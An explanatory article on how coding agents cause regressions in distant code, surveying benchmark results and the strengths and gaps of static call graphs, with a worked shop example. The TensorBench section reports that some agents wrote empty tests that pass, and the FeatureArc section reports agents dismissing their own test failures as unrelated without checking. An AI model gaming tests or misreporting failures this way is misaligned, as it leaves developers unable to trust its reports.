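# Giving coding agents knowledge of a codebase's dependencies before they edit

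## What does it mean for an edit to break code somewhere else?

A coding agent is a program in which a large language model works on software in a loop, searching a project's files, reading some, editing a few and running commands to check the result. The project's files and their history form a repository. Any sizeable repository contains many dependencies. One piece of code depends on another if it can behave differently when the other changes, and the two may be in distant files that different people wrote years apart. An edit can therefore be correct where the agent makes it and still cause a fault in code the agent never opened. Such a fault is a nonlocal bug. It is also a regression if the affected code worked before the edit.

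Human programmers have the same problem, and software engineers developed methods for it decades before coding agents existed. A call graph shows which functions in a program call which others. Impact analysis lists the code that an edit may affect. Regression test selection picks the tests whose results the edit could change. Researchers have begun to test whether these methods can show an agent the dependencies early enough to prevent broken code.

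### How a coding agent finds its way around

A language model on its own can only produce text. The harness, the program around the model that gives it tools, prompts and limits, turns some of that text into action. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness sends the model the user's request along with instructions and a list of tools. The model replies with either a final message or a request to run a tool. If it requests a tool, the harness runs it, appends the output to the text so far and sends everything back to the model. The cycle repeats until the model replies with a final message.

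In *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents*, Valente (2026) writes the loop in 18 lines of Python for Ark, a minimal agent for teaching and research. Ark's five tools let the model list the files in a directory, read a file, search for text, run the project's tests, and finish by submitting a patch (a list of lines to remove and add). Commercial agents have more tools and much more surrounding code, but they follow the same steps. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, an instruction such as "fix the failing tests" may lead the agent to run the tests, read the error output, search for the relevant files, read and edit them, and run the tests again.

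The agent has to search because repositories are large and a model's context window limits how much text it can process at once. The repositories in SWE-bench, a widely used set of test tasks for coding agents, average about 3,000 files and 438,000 lines of code, excluding tests (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023). The agent usually searches with grep, a command that prints every line containing a given piece of text. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a study of the source code of 13 open-source agents, found that eight leave navigation to the model, which issues grep and similar commands and interprets the results. The other five put more of the work into the harness, for instance by parsing the code beforehand.

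With plain text search, an agent can explore files much as a developer explores an unfamiliar codebase, and nobody has to build an index first, an advantage noted in *Deep Agentic Search for Repository-Level Code Question Answering* (2026). Text search is also fast and works in any programming language, even on code that is currently broken. Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026) acknowledge these advantages in *How Much Static Structure Do Code Agents Need?*, but point out that grep returns lines that contain a word and leaves the relations between pieces of code, such as which function calls which, implicit. The agent has to reconstruct those relations through further searches, and it may not think of the right ones.

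### A small shop

The invented program below, for a small online shop, illustrates the difficulty. Each comment with a file name marks the start of a new file.

```python
# money.py
def parse_amount(text):
    return float(text)              # "12.50" becomes 12.5 dollars

# cart.py
from money import parse_amount

def cart_total(prices):
    return sum(parse_amount(p) for p in prices)

# invoice.py
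from cart import cart_total

def render_invoice(prices):
    return f"Total: ${cart_total(prices):.2f}\nThank you for your order"

# exporters.py
from money import parse_amount

def export_csv(prices, path):
    with open(path, "w") as out:
        for p in prices:
            out.write(f"{parse_amount(p)}\n")

# jobs.py
import exporters

def run_export(kind, prices, path):
    exporter = getattr(exporters, "export_" + kind)
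    exporter(prices, path)

# report.py
def load_report(path):
    with open(path) as lines:
        return sum(float(line) for line in lines)     # dollars
```

A function is a named piece of code that takes input and usually returns a result. When one function runs another, the first is the caller and the second is the callee. `cart_total` calls `parse_amount`, and `render_invoice` calls `cart_total`, so `render_invoice` is an indirect caller of `parse_amount`.

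The shop's owners now open an issue, a written request in the project's tracker. They want `parse_amount` to return whole cents, so that the text "12.50" becomes 1250. This would avoid the small rounding errors that come with fractions of a dollar. They mention no other function, but they assume that totals, invoices and exported files will stay in dollars.

The one-line edit, `return round(float(text) * 100)`, does exactly what the issue requests. It also makes `cart_total` a hundred times too large, so a customer with a $20 order receives an invoice for $2000.00. For a sale of $12.50, `export_csv` now writes 1250 into the file, and `load_report` reads that as $1,250 because it treats every number in the file as dollars. Nothing crashes, because every function still receives and returns a number, so this kind of damage is easy to ship.

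Suppose the agent is careful and runs grep for "parse_amount" first. Outside the tests, it finds five lines: the definition, and an import and a call in each of `cart.py` and `exporters.py`. The calls are in `cart_total` and `export_csv`, the two direct callers. The search misses `render_invoice`, `run_export` and `load_report` because none of them contains that name.

How much that matters depends on what the agent does next. If it converts cents back to dollars in both direct callers, the whole shop keeps working, and grep was enough. But the agent might just as easily have `cart_total` return cents, because sums of cents are exact, and then the invoices would be wrong. To choose well between the two designs, it needs to know what code uses `cart_total`, which it could find with a second search.

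The export is harder to trace. A search for "export_csv" finds only the definition, because `run_export` builds the name from "export_" and "csv" at runtime. Call graphs drawn from source code tend to miss this link too. With no visible callers, the function looks like dead code, and an agent could reasonably leave it alone or let it write cents. Searching for the file name `exporters` would lead to `run_export`, but nothing in the first results suggests that search. `export_csv` and `load_report` share a file on disk, and both rely on the unwritten convention that its numbers are in dollars, but no function name connects them.

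### Tests, and what a failing one means

An automated test is a short function that runs part of a program and passes if the outcome matches a value that a programmer wrote down in advance. The shop has 20 tests. Five of them can change result if `parse_amount` returns something different, and a sixth looks as if it could.

| Test | What it runs | Outcome before the edit | Outcome if only `parse_amount` changes |
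|---|---|---|---|
| `test_money` | `parse_amount` on "12.50" | 12.5 | 1250 |
| `test_cart` | `cart_total` on "12.50" and "7.50" | 20.0 | 2000 |
| `test_invoice` | `render_invoice` on the same cart | $20.00 | $2000.00 |
| `test_export` | `run_export` on "12.50", then reads the file | 12.5 | 1250 |
| `test_report` | `run_export` on "12.50", then `load_report` | 12.5 | 1250.0 |
| `test_invoice_footer` | `render_invoice` on an empty cart | thank-you line | the same line |

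`test_invoice_footer` runs `render_invoice` and `cart_total`, but its empty cart has no prices, so `parse_amount` never runs and the edit cannot affect the result. The remaining fourteen tests cover topics such as stock levels and addresses, and run none of these functions.

With the one-line edit in place, all five of the first tests fail. `test_money` should change because the owners want new behaviour, so somebody has to replace its expected value of 12.5 with 1250. The other four tests fail because the edit broke something. The test output doesn't distinguish the two cases, so telling them apart requires knowing what the change was for.

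### How benchmarks score a change

SWE-bench builds this distinction into its scoring. Jimenez and colleagues started from about 90,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) in 12 popular Python repositories and kept the accepted ones that resolved an issue and also changed the project's tests. They then ran those tests on the old code and again with the human fix in place. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass after the fix, so a correct change must make them pass. Pass-to-pass tests pass both times and must still pass after a correct change. The resulting benchmark has 2,294 tasks, and the median task has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests.

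The agent receives the issue and the old repository, but not the tests that will score it. A task is solved only if every test in both groups passes. The share of tasks an agent solves is its resolve rate, which is usually the main figure reported. In *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models*, Jiang, Lo and Liu (2025) found it in 76.4% of the 242 papers they surveyed.

If the shop were a SWE-bench task, the rewritten `test_money`, which expects 1250, would be the fail-to-pass test. `test_cart`, `test_invoice`, `test_export` and `test_report` would be pass-to-pass tests if the benchmark ran them. The one-line edit would pass the first test and fail the other four, so the task would count as unsolved.

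SWE-bench takes its tests only from the test files that the original pull request edited. If the owners' fix had edited only the test file that contains `test_money`, the benchmark would run only that file, and a change that sends out $2000 invoices could count as a success. The resolve rate also gives zero both to an agent that did nothing and to one that fixed the issue but corrupted the sales report. The results of the pass-to-pass tests, which the benchmark already runs, would distinguish the two agents, but *TDAD* (Alonso, Yovine and Braberman, 2026) points out that the public rankings leave them out.

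The tasks themselves also have problems. Much of the research on agents and dependencies, including the experiments of Lin and colleagues and Alonso and colleagues, uses SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that software engineers screened for OpenAI in 2024. OpenAI has since stopped reporting scores on it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that one of the company's models had not solved reliably, and reports that 59.4% of them had serious flaws in their tests or descriptions, such as tests that reject correct solutions. Leading models could also recite some of the original fixes from memory. OpenAI then recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a newer set with the same kind of scoring, on which the best models went from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI withdrew that recommendation after a second audit, and its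 *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

Absolute scores on these benchmarks therefore deserve little weight. Comparing one agent with and without a dependency tool on the same tasks is more reliable, because a task that nobody can pass lowers both scores equally. Memorization is a bigger problem for this comparison. A model that has memorized the fix has less use for dependency information, so contaminated tasks probably make such tools look less useful than they are.

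### When the information arrives

An agent can get information about dependencies at three moments, and it can do different things with it at each.

An agent that has this information before it edits can still use it to design the change. Lin and colleagues insert a comment above each function in the source files, listing the functions that use it. Above `parse_amount`, the comment would name `cart_total` and `export_csv`, and the agent would see both as soon as it opened the file, without having to think to search for them. A fuller list that also covered indirect dependents could include `render_invoice`, which would give the agent a reason to convert back to dollars early.

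After editing but before submitting, the agent can still repair what it broke, so it needs to know which tests to run. In the shop it can run all 20, since they take seconds. In a large project the full suite can be too slow, and Alonso and colleagues observe that running only the tests near the changed files misses indirect dependencies. Their tool, TDAD, gives the agent a text file that matches source files to tests. The agent makes its fix, looks up the files it has touched, runs the tests listed there and corrects what it broke. They call this "pre-change" analysis, but the agent consults the file after editing, before it submits the patch.

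After the agent submits a change, many projects check it with continuous integration, a service that runs tests on every submitted change. Regression test selection is traditionally used at this stage to save machine time. A failure here still keeps the bad change out, if the right test was among those selected. But the agent has finished by then, so the failure goes to a human reviewer or to a new session of the agent, which starts without the earlier conversation unless someone resumes the old one. A benchmark's hidden tests also run at this stage, and the agent gets no second attempt.

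## How often do coding agents break what already worked?

SWE-bench grades a change once and then discards it, so its score misses damage that appears only when someone builds on the change. In 2026, several research groups kept the agent's code and gave the agent its next task in that code. Others counted broken tests directly. The breakage rates they found range from about one edit in forty to almost one in two. They depend heavily on how large the edits are, whether the agent may run the tests, and whether any test covers the damaged behaviour.

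### Twenty requests in a row

Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, tested ten models in the same minimal harness on BOBA-Bench. The benchmark has 280 chains of 20 requests, drawn from the histories of 140 open-source Python projects. For each request, they took a run of consecutive commits (saved changes) that altered both code and tests, and kept it if its new tests failed before the commits and passed after them (fail-to-pass tests). A language model then wrote a specification from those tests.

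The agent starts each request in a fresh conversation, with only this text and the repository as it left it after the previous request. When it submits, a separate program runs the hidden tests for this request and all earlier ones, except tests that the developers' own later changes made obsolete. The agent doesn't see the results, and the next request follows whether or not the tests pass. A chain counts as complete if the final repository passes every hidden test.

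Agents completed 95% of requests given singly but only 51% of chains. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, completed 67% of chains, and the weakest, Claude Opus 4.8, completed 39%. Much of the drop comes from failures accumulating over a chain. An agent that succeeds at each request with probability 0.95, independently of the others, has a 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, chance of completing twenty without a failure. In the experiment, agents finished 39% of chains without missing a request or breaking a passing test. The 51% completion rate is higher because it depends only on the final state, and a later request sometimes repairs an earlier fault.

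An unnoticed mistake in a chain of requests also makes later requests more likely to fail. The next request failed its own tests 18 percentage points more often on average. Some of that gap arises because hard requests tend to cluster, so Cuadron and Gupta had three models attempt the same requests starting from the developers' code. The models still failed 9 to 19 points less often there, though for one of them the difference could be chance. Whether the starting code worked mattered much more than who wrote it. When the code had passed all its tests, each model did about as well on its own work as on the developers', within 4 points.

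A coding agent can fail a request by missing its goal or by breaking something that already worked, which is a regression. Of the 1,645 first failures in a chain of requests, 44.4% were regressions. In 38.5%, the new feature passed all its tests and only earlier behaviour broke, so a grader that ran only the new tests would have accepted the change. Across all 55,545 graded requests, 1,403 broke a test that had passed before, or about one in forty. Because this risk adds up over a chain, a passing test broke at some point in 23% to 43% of attempts, depending on the model.

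The benchmark accounts for some of the failures. A second model re-ran doubtful cases and traced 795 of the 4,787 failed requests to hidden tests that were stricter than the specification or conflicted with it. However, another model or another attempt had passed 4,614 of the 4,787 requests, which means few of them were impossible.

### Why the agents did not notice

The agents ran some tests before 97% of submissions, but a passing run was little evidence that the requested change worked. Submissions that followed a passing run failed the hidden tests for that change 8.3% of the time, against 8.6% for all submissions.

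Adding a second agent as a reviewer would not have solved the problem either. Cuadron and Gupta gave each model 2,180 finished implementations, half correct and half wrong, and let it write and run tests. The models judged 53% of them correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. Seven models accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong code, while the other three rejected 41% to 58% of the correct code.

Outside feedback helped more. In another run, the agent was told after each failed request only that verification had failed, and had one chance to repair its work. Chain completion rose from 51% to 59%, with gains of 1 to 22 points depending on the model. Agents fixed only a tenth to a third of their misses with this message, and a quarter to a half when it also named the failing test. This is encouraging for tools that direct an agent to particular tests. However, the repairs also broke passing tests,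 raising the share of chains with such a break by 3 to 9 points.

### Tests that the agent could not run

A model that labelled the cause of each failure attributed 1,251 failed requests to an agent's edit breaking a test that had passed before. In 1,111 of these (89%), the edit broke hidden tests of an earlier request in the same chain. In 126, it broke only tests from the original repository.

A tool can point an agent only to tests in its repository, and the hidden tests were never there. Suppose an agent had written the shop's export code in an earlier request, and `test_export` and `test_report` existed only in the grader's copy. An agent that now changes `parse_amount` to return cents could run all 18 remaining tests, fix the cart and the invoice until every test passes, and still ship a sales file with amounts a hundred times too large.

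Ordinary projects are usually in a better position, because developers tend to add tests along with a feature. Cuadron and Gupta also tried leaving the tests from earlier requests in the repository. For the two models with clean runs in both conditions, success on the next request was roughly 93% to 95% without these tests and 4 to 5 points higher with them, so the visible tests removed more than half of the failures. Some of the gain may have come from the tests revealing names and conventions that the next request assumed.

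### When the next task starts from the agent's own code

A chain of tasks alone cannot show whether a later task failed because it was hard or because the code it built on was bad. In *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) separated these causes by running each later task twice, once starting from the developers' earlier changes and once from the agent's own. Their benchmark, SWE-Maintain, has 100 episodes of three consecutive tasks from 50 Python projects. Before using an episode, they replayed the developers' changes in order and checked that the tests of earlier tasks kept passing, apart from a few that a later change deliberately replaced. If one of the remaining tests fails in the agent's version, the agent's code is at fault.

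Five coding systems, each run with two models, produced 1,996 pairs of runs. The share of tasks that agents solved was 5.6 percentage points lower when they started from their own code, and all ten combinations of system and model did worse. The gap grew to 14.0 points when the tests from all earlier tasks also had to pass. Two-thirds of the agent-built starting points already failed some earlier test, and only 1.9% of the tasks begun from them ended with every test passing.

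The two-thirds figure counts unfinished work as well as regressions, because an earlier test also fails if the agent never solved the earlier task. Pan and colleagues attribute the harm mainly to failures of either kind that the next task inherits. Where the inherited code passed all earlier tests and did not already solve the next task, agents did 2.7 points better on their own code than on the developers', a difference small enough to be chance.

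Patel and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison with CodeThread. According to Cuadron and Gupta, it poses each follow-on issue twice, once on human-written code and once on agent-written code. CodeThread has about 1,400 tasks from 78 projects, but it grades only one change per task, so it cannot show whether faults accumulate.

*FEATUREARC* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar decline in success but far fewer regressions. Each of its 73 tasks, in Python, TypeScript, Rust or Go, develops a single feature over 2 to 10 stages. Across ten agents, 62.7% of runs passed the first stage and 28.5% ended with the whole feature working. Errors left in the code from previous stages contributed to 72.9% of failed later stages. Behaviour that existed before the feature was broken in only 3.3% of the runs whose finished feature worked, and in 11.1% of all runs.

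FeatureArc differs from BOBA-Bench in ways that would lower the number of regressions. Its tasks average 3.6 stages instead of 20 requests, and the agent keeps one conversation throughout, so it may still have access to its earlier requirements. In BOBA-Bench, the agent loses access to them after every request. At a rate of one regression in forty requests, three or four requests would break something in roughly one run in eleven, much closer to the FeatureArc figures than the 23% to 43% for a full chain.

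SlopCodeBench, by Orlanski and colleagues (2026), also makes agents extend their own code, in 36 hand-written problems with 196 checkpoints. By the strict count that Cuadron and Gupta reproduce, the best model solved 29 checkpoints and the next best 22. These results confirm that long sequences are hard, but the counts are too small to rank the leading models and don't distinguish regressions from unmet requirements.

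### Large changes to one shared codebase

The highest break rates come from a single project. *TensorBench* (Yan and Kjolstad, 2026) tested seven agents on 199 tasks in Scorch, a Python framework of about 11,000 lines for computing with tensors (arrays of numbers with any number of dimensions). Scorch translates each operation into fast C++ code through several shared steps, so a small mistake in one step can break many operations. The existing tests are well suited to catching such mistakes because most generate random inputs and compare the results with those of a trusted implementation, usually the PyTorch library.

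Five of the tasks ask for a restructuring, and the rest ask for a new feature. A run passes only if all existing tests and any tests the agent wrote pass. Agents can write empty tests that pass, and an audit found that some did. The break rate is easier to interpret because it counts only changes that made at least one existing test fail.

| Model and harness | Tasks passed | Tasks with an existing test broken |
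|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Code | 64.8% | 16.1% |
| GPT-5.5, Codex | 58.8% | 23.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Code | 42.7% | 27.1% |
| GPT-5.4, Codex | 38.7% | 36.7% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, Codex | 36.2% | 28.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini CLI | 31.7% | 44.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder, OpenHands | 22.1% | 45.2% |

Within the Claude and GPT families, agents broke existing tests in 16.1% to 36.7% of their tasks, and the two weakest agents overall did so in nearly half. Agents that pass more tasks generally break existing tests less often, but GPT-5.4 passed slightly more tasks than GPT-5.3-Codex and broke existing tests in 73 tasks, compared with 56 for GPT-5.3-Codex.

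The task descriptions told the agents not to run the test suite. Nothing enforced this, but the instruction probably raised the breakage rates. The experiment comes close to measuring what agents break when they rely only on reading the code. Agents allowed to run the tests could catch some of this damage before submitting, because these tests are in the repository, unlike the hidden ones in BOBA-Bench. The runs also date from April 2026, and stronger models have appeared since.

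The changes also differ in size. On TensorBench, the median successful change by Claude Opus 4.7 altered 808 lines, whereas the developers' own change for the median BOBA-Bench request altered 73. TensorBench is therefore a better guide to ambitious changes in tightly connected code, and BOBA-Bench to a series of smaller ones.

None of these projects is large. The median BOBA-Bench chain starts from a program of about 1,200 lines, and the median SWE-Maintain repository has 1,744 lines of Python. An agent can read that much in full. SWE-bench repositories are hundreds of times larger on average, which makes dependencies much harder to find by reading, so these results may understate how often agents overlook dependencies in large projects.

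### Three ways to break distant code

A dependency tool can prevent a regression only if missing information caused it. The evidence suggests three causes of regressions, and a single regression can have more than one.

**The agent does not see the dependency.** In the shop, an agent that stops after one search misses `render_invoice` this way. Call graphs and impact analysis address this directly if they contain the link. It is unknown how often this happens. Cuadron and Gupta label failures by what went wrong in the code and do not record whether the agent had opened the code that broke. The 31 TensorBench tasks that both of the strongest agents failed were mostly changes to the compiler's shared internals, which fits this explanation. But Yan and Kjolstad attribute the difficulty to reasoning about invariants, the conditions that all parts of the compiler rely on, which a list of callers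 would not supply.

**The agent sees the dependency but misjudges it.** In one BOBA-Bench chain, GPT-5.6 worked on cleo, a Python library for command-line programs. In request 8, it added three decorators (markers above a function that change how Python treats it). Two of them, used alone, registered the function as a command. Request 9 asked that the three work together. The agent, now in a new conversation, read the existing code and considered whether anyone might rely on how a lone decorator behaved. It saw in the history that the decorators were new and concluded there was "no earlier decorator contract to preserve". Its rewrite passed the new test but broke two tests from request 8.

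Request 9 contributed to the failure because it did not mention lone decorators, and four other models broke the same two tests. But the agent had already found the relevant code, so a list of dependencies would have added little. It needed a record of the behavior request 8 required, either as text or as a test.

Agents can also misjudge a test failure they have seen. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, 367 stages ended with the agent's own tests failing. In 321 of these, the agent declared the failure unrelated to its work or older than its change, but it had run the same test on the starting code to check in only 23 of those cases. Some of the dismissals were probably right, because 45% of the stages that ended this way still passed the hidden tests for the new behaviour. A tool that runs the affected tests before and after the edit could at least show whether a failure is new, without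 relying on the agent's opinion.

**When no test covers the dependency,** the damage produces no failure for anyone to notice. This was usually the case in BOBA-Bench, where most of the tests that broke were not in the repository, and it was also the case in the cleo regression. Regression test selection cannot help because it only chooses among existing tests. Asking the agent to write more tests may not help much either. In FeatureArc, stages that ended with the agent's own tests passing met the hidden tests for the new behaviour 52.7% of the time, compared with 50.4% for all stages. Impact analysis can still help because it lists code whether or not a test runs it. It could name `render_invoice` even in a shop with no tests.

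## What does a static call graph know about a program, and what does it miss?

A call graph can lead an agent from `parse_amount` to `render_invoice` only if it contains the arrows that connect them. A dynamic call graph records the calls that happen while the program runs, so every arrow in it is real, but it covers only the inputs that somebody tried. A static call graph comes from the source code alone and can include code that nobody has run. However, source code does not always show which function a call will reach.

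### From source files to arrows

Building a static call graph starts with a parser, which reads each file and produces a syntax tree that records the role of each piece of text. In the tree for `cart.py`, `parse_amount` appears once as an imported name and once as the function called inside the definition of `cart_total`. A comment that mentioned `parse_amount` would not count as a call, although grep would print it.

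The tool then lists all six of the shop's definitions, each with its file, as in `money.parse_amount` and `cart.cart_total`. The file is needed because a large project may contain dozens of functions called `load` or `run`.

Next, the tool works out which definition each call refers to, a step called resolution. `cart.py` contains the line `from money import parse_amount`, so `parse_amount` in that file means `money.parse_amount`, and the tool draws an arrow to it from `cart_total`. In the same way, it draws arrows from `export_csv` to `parse_amount` and from `render_invoice` to `cart_total`. A graph of the repository usually leaves out calls to Python's own functions, such as `sum` and `float`, because they are defined elsewhere.

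Many tools also add links of other kinds. An import edge joins a file to each file it imports, and an inheritance edge joins a class to the class it extends. For the shop, the result looks like this:

```
Calls in the graph
    render_invoice ---> cart_total ---> parse_amount
    export_csv -----------------------> parse_amount

A real call that the graph lacks
    run_export - - - -> export_csv

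A dependency that is not a call
    export_csv ~ ~ ~ (file on disk) ~ ~ ~ load_report
```

The first gap comes from `getattr`, which fetches an item from a module by a name that `run_export` builds only at runtime. But the import edge from `jobs.py` to `exporters.py` remains, so an agent could still find `run_export` by asking which files import `exporters.py`.

*EA-Graph* (Hsu, Chi and Everett, 2026) adds stored data to the graph to capture links like the one between `export_csv` and `load_report`. A configuration key or a table entry becomes a node, with edges from the functions that read or write it. In the shop, the exported file would have a write edge from `export_csv` and a read edge from `load_report`. These edges are hard to draw because both functions receive the file's location as an argument, so a tool would have to trace which location each caller supplies.

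How finely such a graph divides the data also matters. In Hsu and colleagues' generated test repositories, an update affected about 17 of 96 behaviours, but tracking changes by whole file flagged about 88 as possibly affected, because many behaviours read different entries of the same file.

No kind of edge records what a function's result means. The change from dollars to cents leaves the shop's graph unchanged, since each function still calls the same functions. The graph can lead an agent to `cart_total`, but the agent has to read the code to find out that the function assumes dollars.

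### Quick tools and thorough ones

The fastest tools rely on syntax and names. Many use tree-sitter, a parser library with grammars for more than 100 languages that produces a usable tree even when a file contains errors, as files often do halfway through an edit. *Codebase-Memory* (Vogel, Meyer-Eschenbach and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that builds graphs this way for 66 languages. To link a call to a definition, the tool works through six rules, each with a confidence score. A match through the file's imports scores 0.95, and a match within the same file scores 0.90. If only one definition in the project has the right name, the match scores 0.75. If several do, the tool picks the nearest one, at 0.55. As a last resort, it compares spellings, at 0.40 or less.

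All three calls in the shop's graph would resolve through imports. Vogel and colleagues estimate that the import and same-file rules resolve about 80% of calls in well-structured code. Names alone don't reveal an object's type, so for Go, C and C++ the tool adds a pass that tracks types.

A language server is a background program that answers an editor's queries, such as where a project uses a given function, by applying the language's rules for imports and types. Quality varies a great deal between servers. *Does a Language Server Save Tokens for Coding Agents?* (Xu, 2026) reports results for two Python servers on one function in the requests library, where pylsp found 5 of 15 uses and pyright found 14.

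Pyright also needed Xu's harness to open all the source files first, which took about 15 seconds for a project of 19 files. Before that, a query from the function's definition returned only the definition itself. An agent that queries too early gets an incomplete list with no warning. Once ready, a language server avoids grep's false matches in comments and strings. Agents that listed call sites with grep had a precision of 0.76, compared with 1.00 for those that used pyright, but Xu used pyright's own list as the answer key, so the perfect score was close to guaranteed.

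Whole-program analysis follows values from one function to another across all the files. PyCG, a call graph builder for Python (Salis, Sotiropoulos et al., 2021), works this way, as does PyFlow, a newer framework (Yao, Gu and Yan, 2026). PyFlow first finds the files and their imports, then parses them, builds the class hierarchy and traces the possible paths through each function. To resolve a call, it tries the objects it has tracked, then direct calls, then type annotations, and finally plain name matching. In programs built on web frameworks such as Django, which register much of their code indirectly, it relies on the last two methods for most of the calls it resolves.

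The time to build a graph depends on the method as much as on the size of the code:

| Tool | Code | Build time |
|---|---|---|
| PyCG | five Python projects of up to 3,500 lines | 0.77 s on average |
| CodeAnchor | pytest, 73,000 lines | 6.8 s |
| CodeAnchor | scikit-learn, 247,000 lines | 21.1 s |
| CodeAnchor | astropy, 341,000 lines | 58.4 s |
| CodeAnchor | Django, 367,000 lines | 133.4 s |
| Codebase-Memory | Django | about 6 s |
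| Codebase-Memory | Linux kernel, 28 million lines | about 3 min |

CodeAnchor, Lin and colleagues' tool for writing callers into comments, combines PyCG with simpler passes over the syntax trees. They describe its running time as nearly proportional to the number of lines and the size of the graph. The number of lines alone is a poor predictor, since Django has 8% more lines than astropy but took more than twice as long. The two Django times come from different machines, so the difference between them is only a rough estimate of the time the simpler method saves.

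Analyses that do more with the graph can take far longer. Yao and colleagues tested 206 versions of real Python projects with a security check that follows data through the whole program, and the check hit a ten-minute limit on 45 of them. A coding agent can spend a minute or two building the graph at the start of a session, but hardly after every edit.

### Which method does a call run?

Imports identify which function a call such as `parse_amount(p)` runs, but they often don't identify which method a call on an object runs. Showing why requires adding a file to the shop. A class is a template for objects, and its methods are the functions that belong to it. A subclass inherits its parent's methods and may replace them.

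```python
# discounts.py
class Discount:
    def apply(self, total):
        return total

class Voucher(Discount):
    def apply(self, total):
        return total - 5

class Percentage(Discount):
    def apply(self, total):
        return total * 0.9

def discounted(discount, total):
    return discount.apply(total)

def voucher_total(total):
    return discounted(Voucher(), total)
```

`discount.apply` runs a different method depending on the object that `discount` holds. Suppose the shop also has an unrelated class, `Migration`, whose `apply` method updates the database, and a price list elsewhere that creates `Percentage` objects but never passes one to `discounted`. The number of arrows leaving `discounted` in the call graph then depends on how much the tool can determine about which objects `discount` might hold.

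| What the tool uses | Possible targets of `discount.apply` |
|---|---|
| The method's name | `apply` in all four classes |
| The class hierarchy, once it knows that `discount` is a `Discount` | `Discount`, `Voucher`, `Percentage` |
| The hierarchy, limited to classes of which the program creates objects | `Voucher`, `Percentage` |
| The objects that can reach the variable | `Voucher` |

The second and third rows need a starting type. Java programmers declare a type for every variable, but Python programmers may leave it out, as the shop's programmers did. The tool must then rely on names or track the objects.

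Pointer analysis tracks which objects a variable can hold. PyCG uses a simplified form called an assignment graph. When it reaches `discounted(Voucher(), total)`, it records that the parameter `discount` may hold a `Voucher`. It repeats its passes over the program until one adds no new records, and then it draws the arrows. At `discount.apply`, it follows the records from `discount` to `Voucher` and looks for `apply` in that class. If `Voucher` had no `apply` of its own, PyCG would search the parent classes in the order Python uses. It handles functions stored in variables or passed as arguments in the same way.

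PyCG stays fast by ignoring the order of statements, conditions, and which caller supplied a value. If a function sets `send = send_email`, replaces it with `send = send_text` and then calls `send(order)`, PyCG draws arrows to both `send_email` and `send_text`, although the program only calls `send_text`. *Scalable and Precise Application-Centered Call Graph Construction for Python* (2023) attributes false arrows in PyCG's output to ignoring statement order and merging different callers.

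Other omissions leave arrows out of the graph. PyCG does not follow `eval`, which runs text as code, or `getattr`, so its graph also lacks the arrow from `run_export`. It does not model Python's built-in types, and it draws no arrows out of libraries whose source code it doesn't have.

### Missing arrows and false arrows

A call graph is sound if it contains every call that can happen in any run of the program. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a graph with an arrow from every function to every other one is sound and useless. The difficulty is to be sound and precise at once, with few arrows for calls that can never happen. (Salis and colleagues call a graph without false arrows "complete", a word that invites confusion, because such a graph may lack many real calls.)

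`run_export` shows the trade-off between missing possible calls and listing too many. A careful tool could infer that the name must begin with "export_" and draw an arrow to every matching function in `exporters.py`. Today only one function matches, and the arrow is correct. If the file grew to forty exporters, an agent changing `run_export` would get forty arrows. A tool that could not work out the prefix would have to include every function in the file, and a program that also chose the module at runtime could reach almost anything. Most call graph builders draw no arrows in such cases. Lin and colleagues chose this approach deliberately, and their tool records only the relations it can verify.

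When an agent is about to edit, a false arrow wastes the time it takes to open a function and see that it doesn't matter, while a missing arrow can let a corrupted sales report through. That is a reason to accept some false arrows, but not so many that the agent stops reading the list.

More elaborate analysis does not always strike a better balance between including false calls and missing real ones. An algorithm designed for precision should remove only calls that cannot happen, but *Call Graph Soundness in Android Static Analysis* (2024) found that such algorithms for Android apps also left out code that ran. The paper's conclusion casts doubt on precision as a research goal.

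A gap in a call graph would do less harm if the tool reported it. Call graph builders rarely do, according to Rafieian, Hicks and Wei (2026) in *Agentic Root Cause Reasoning and Localization of Unsoundness in Static Call Graph Analysis*. They ran test programs through three established Java tools, WALA, OPAL and Soot, and examined 1,459 calls that happened at runtime but were missing from the static graphs. In one example, similar to `run_export`, a Java program stores a class name in a variable, uses the name to create an object, and calls a method on that object. OPAL resolves the name only if it is written as fixed text at the point of use. Otherwise it silently drops the call and everything that follows from it.

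The CGRizz system has a language model propose why a call is missing and where in the tool's code the failure occurs. It accepts the explanation only if a small test program reproduces the gap, a check on the running program detects the same pattern, and a warning inserted at the suspected place in the tool fires. The model's explanations passed these checks for 151 calls, and a manual audit confirmed all of them. CGRizz matched another 1,227 calls to the same causes. The warnings flagged 74% to 92% of the gaps in programs that CGRizz had not used for training. An agent that received such a warning about `run_export` would at least know to search further.

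Another option is to rewrite the code so that the tool can analyze it. Guided by CGRizz's reports, a coding agent rewrote the problematic code at 30 of 47 places without breaking the programs. In the shop example, `if kind == "csv": exporters.export_csv(prices, path)` would replace the constructed name with a call that any tool can resolve, but each new export format would need a new line.

### How many real calls do the graphs contain?

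Researchers usually measure recall against recorded calls. They run the program, collect the set D of calls that happened, and compare it with the set S of calls in the static graph:

recall = |D ∩ S| / |D|

The same recording cannot measure precision, because a static arrow missing from it may be false or may stand for a call that this run did not reach, as *Where Call Graphs Fall Short* (2026) notes for Android. Measuring both precision and recall requires working out the true graph. In *PyCG*, the first author did this by hand for five Python projects of at most 3,500 lines, spending about ten hours on each. Of PyCG's arrows, 99.2% were correct, and they covered 69.9% of the real calls. Recall ranged from 61.6% to 89.7% across projects. Two older tools, Pyan and Depends, found 20.6% and 14.4% of the calls.

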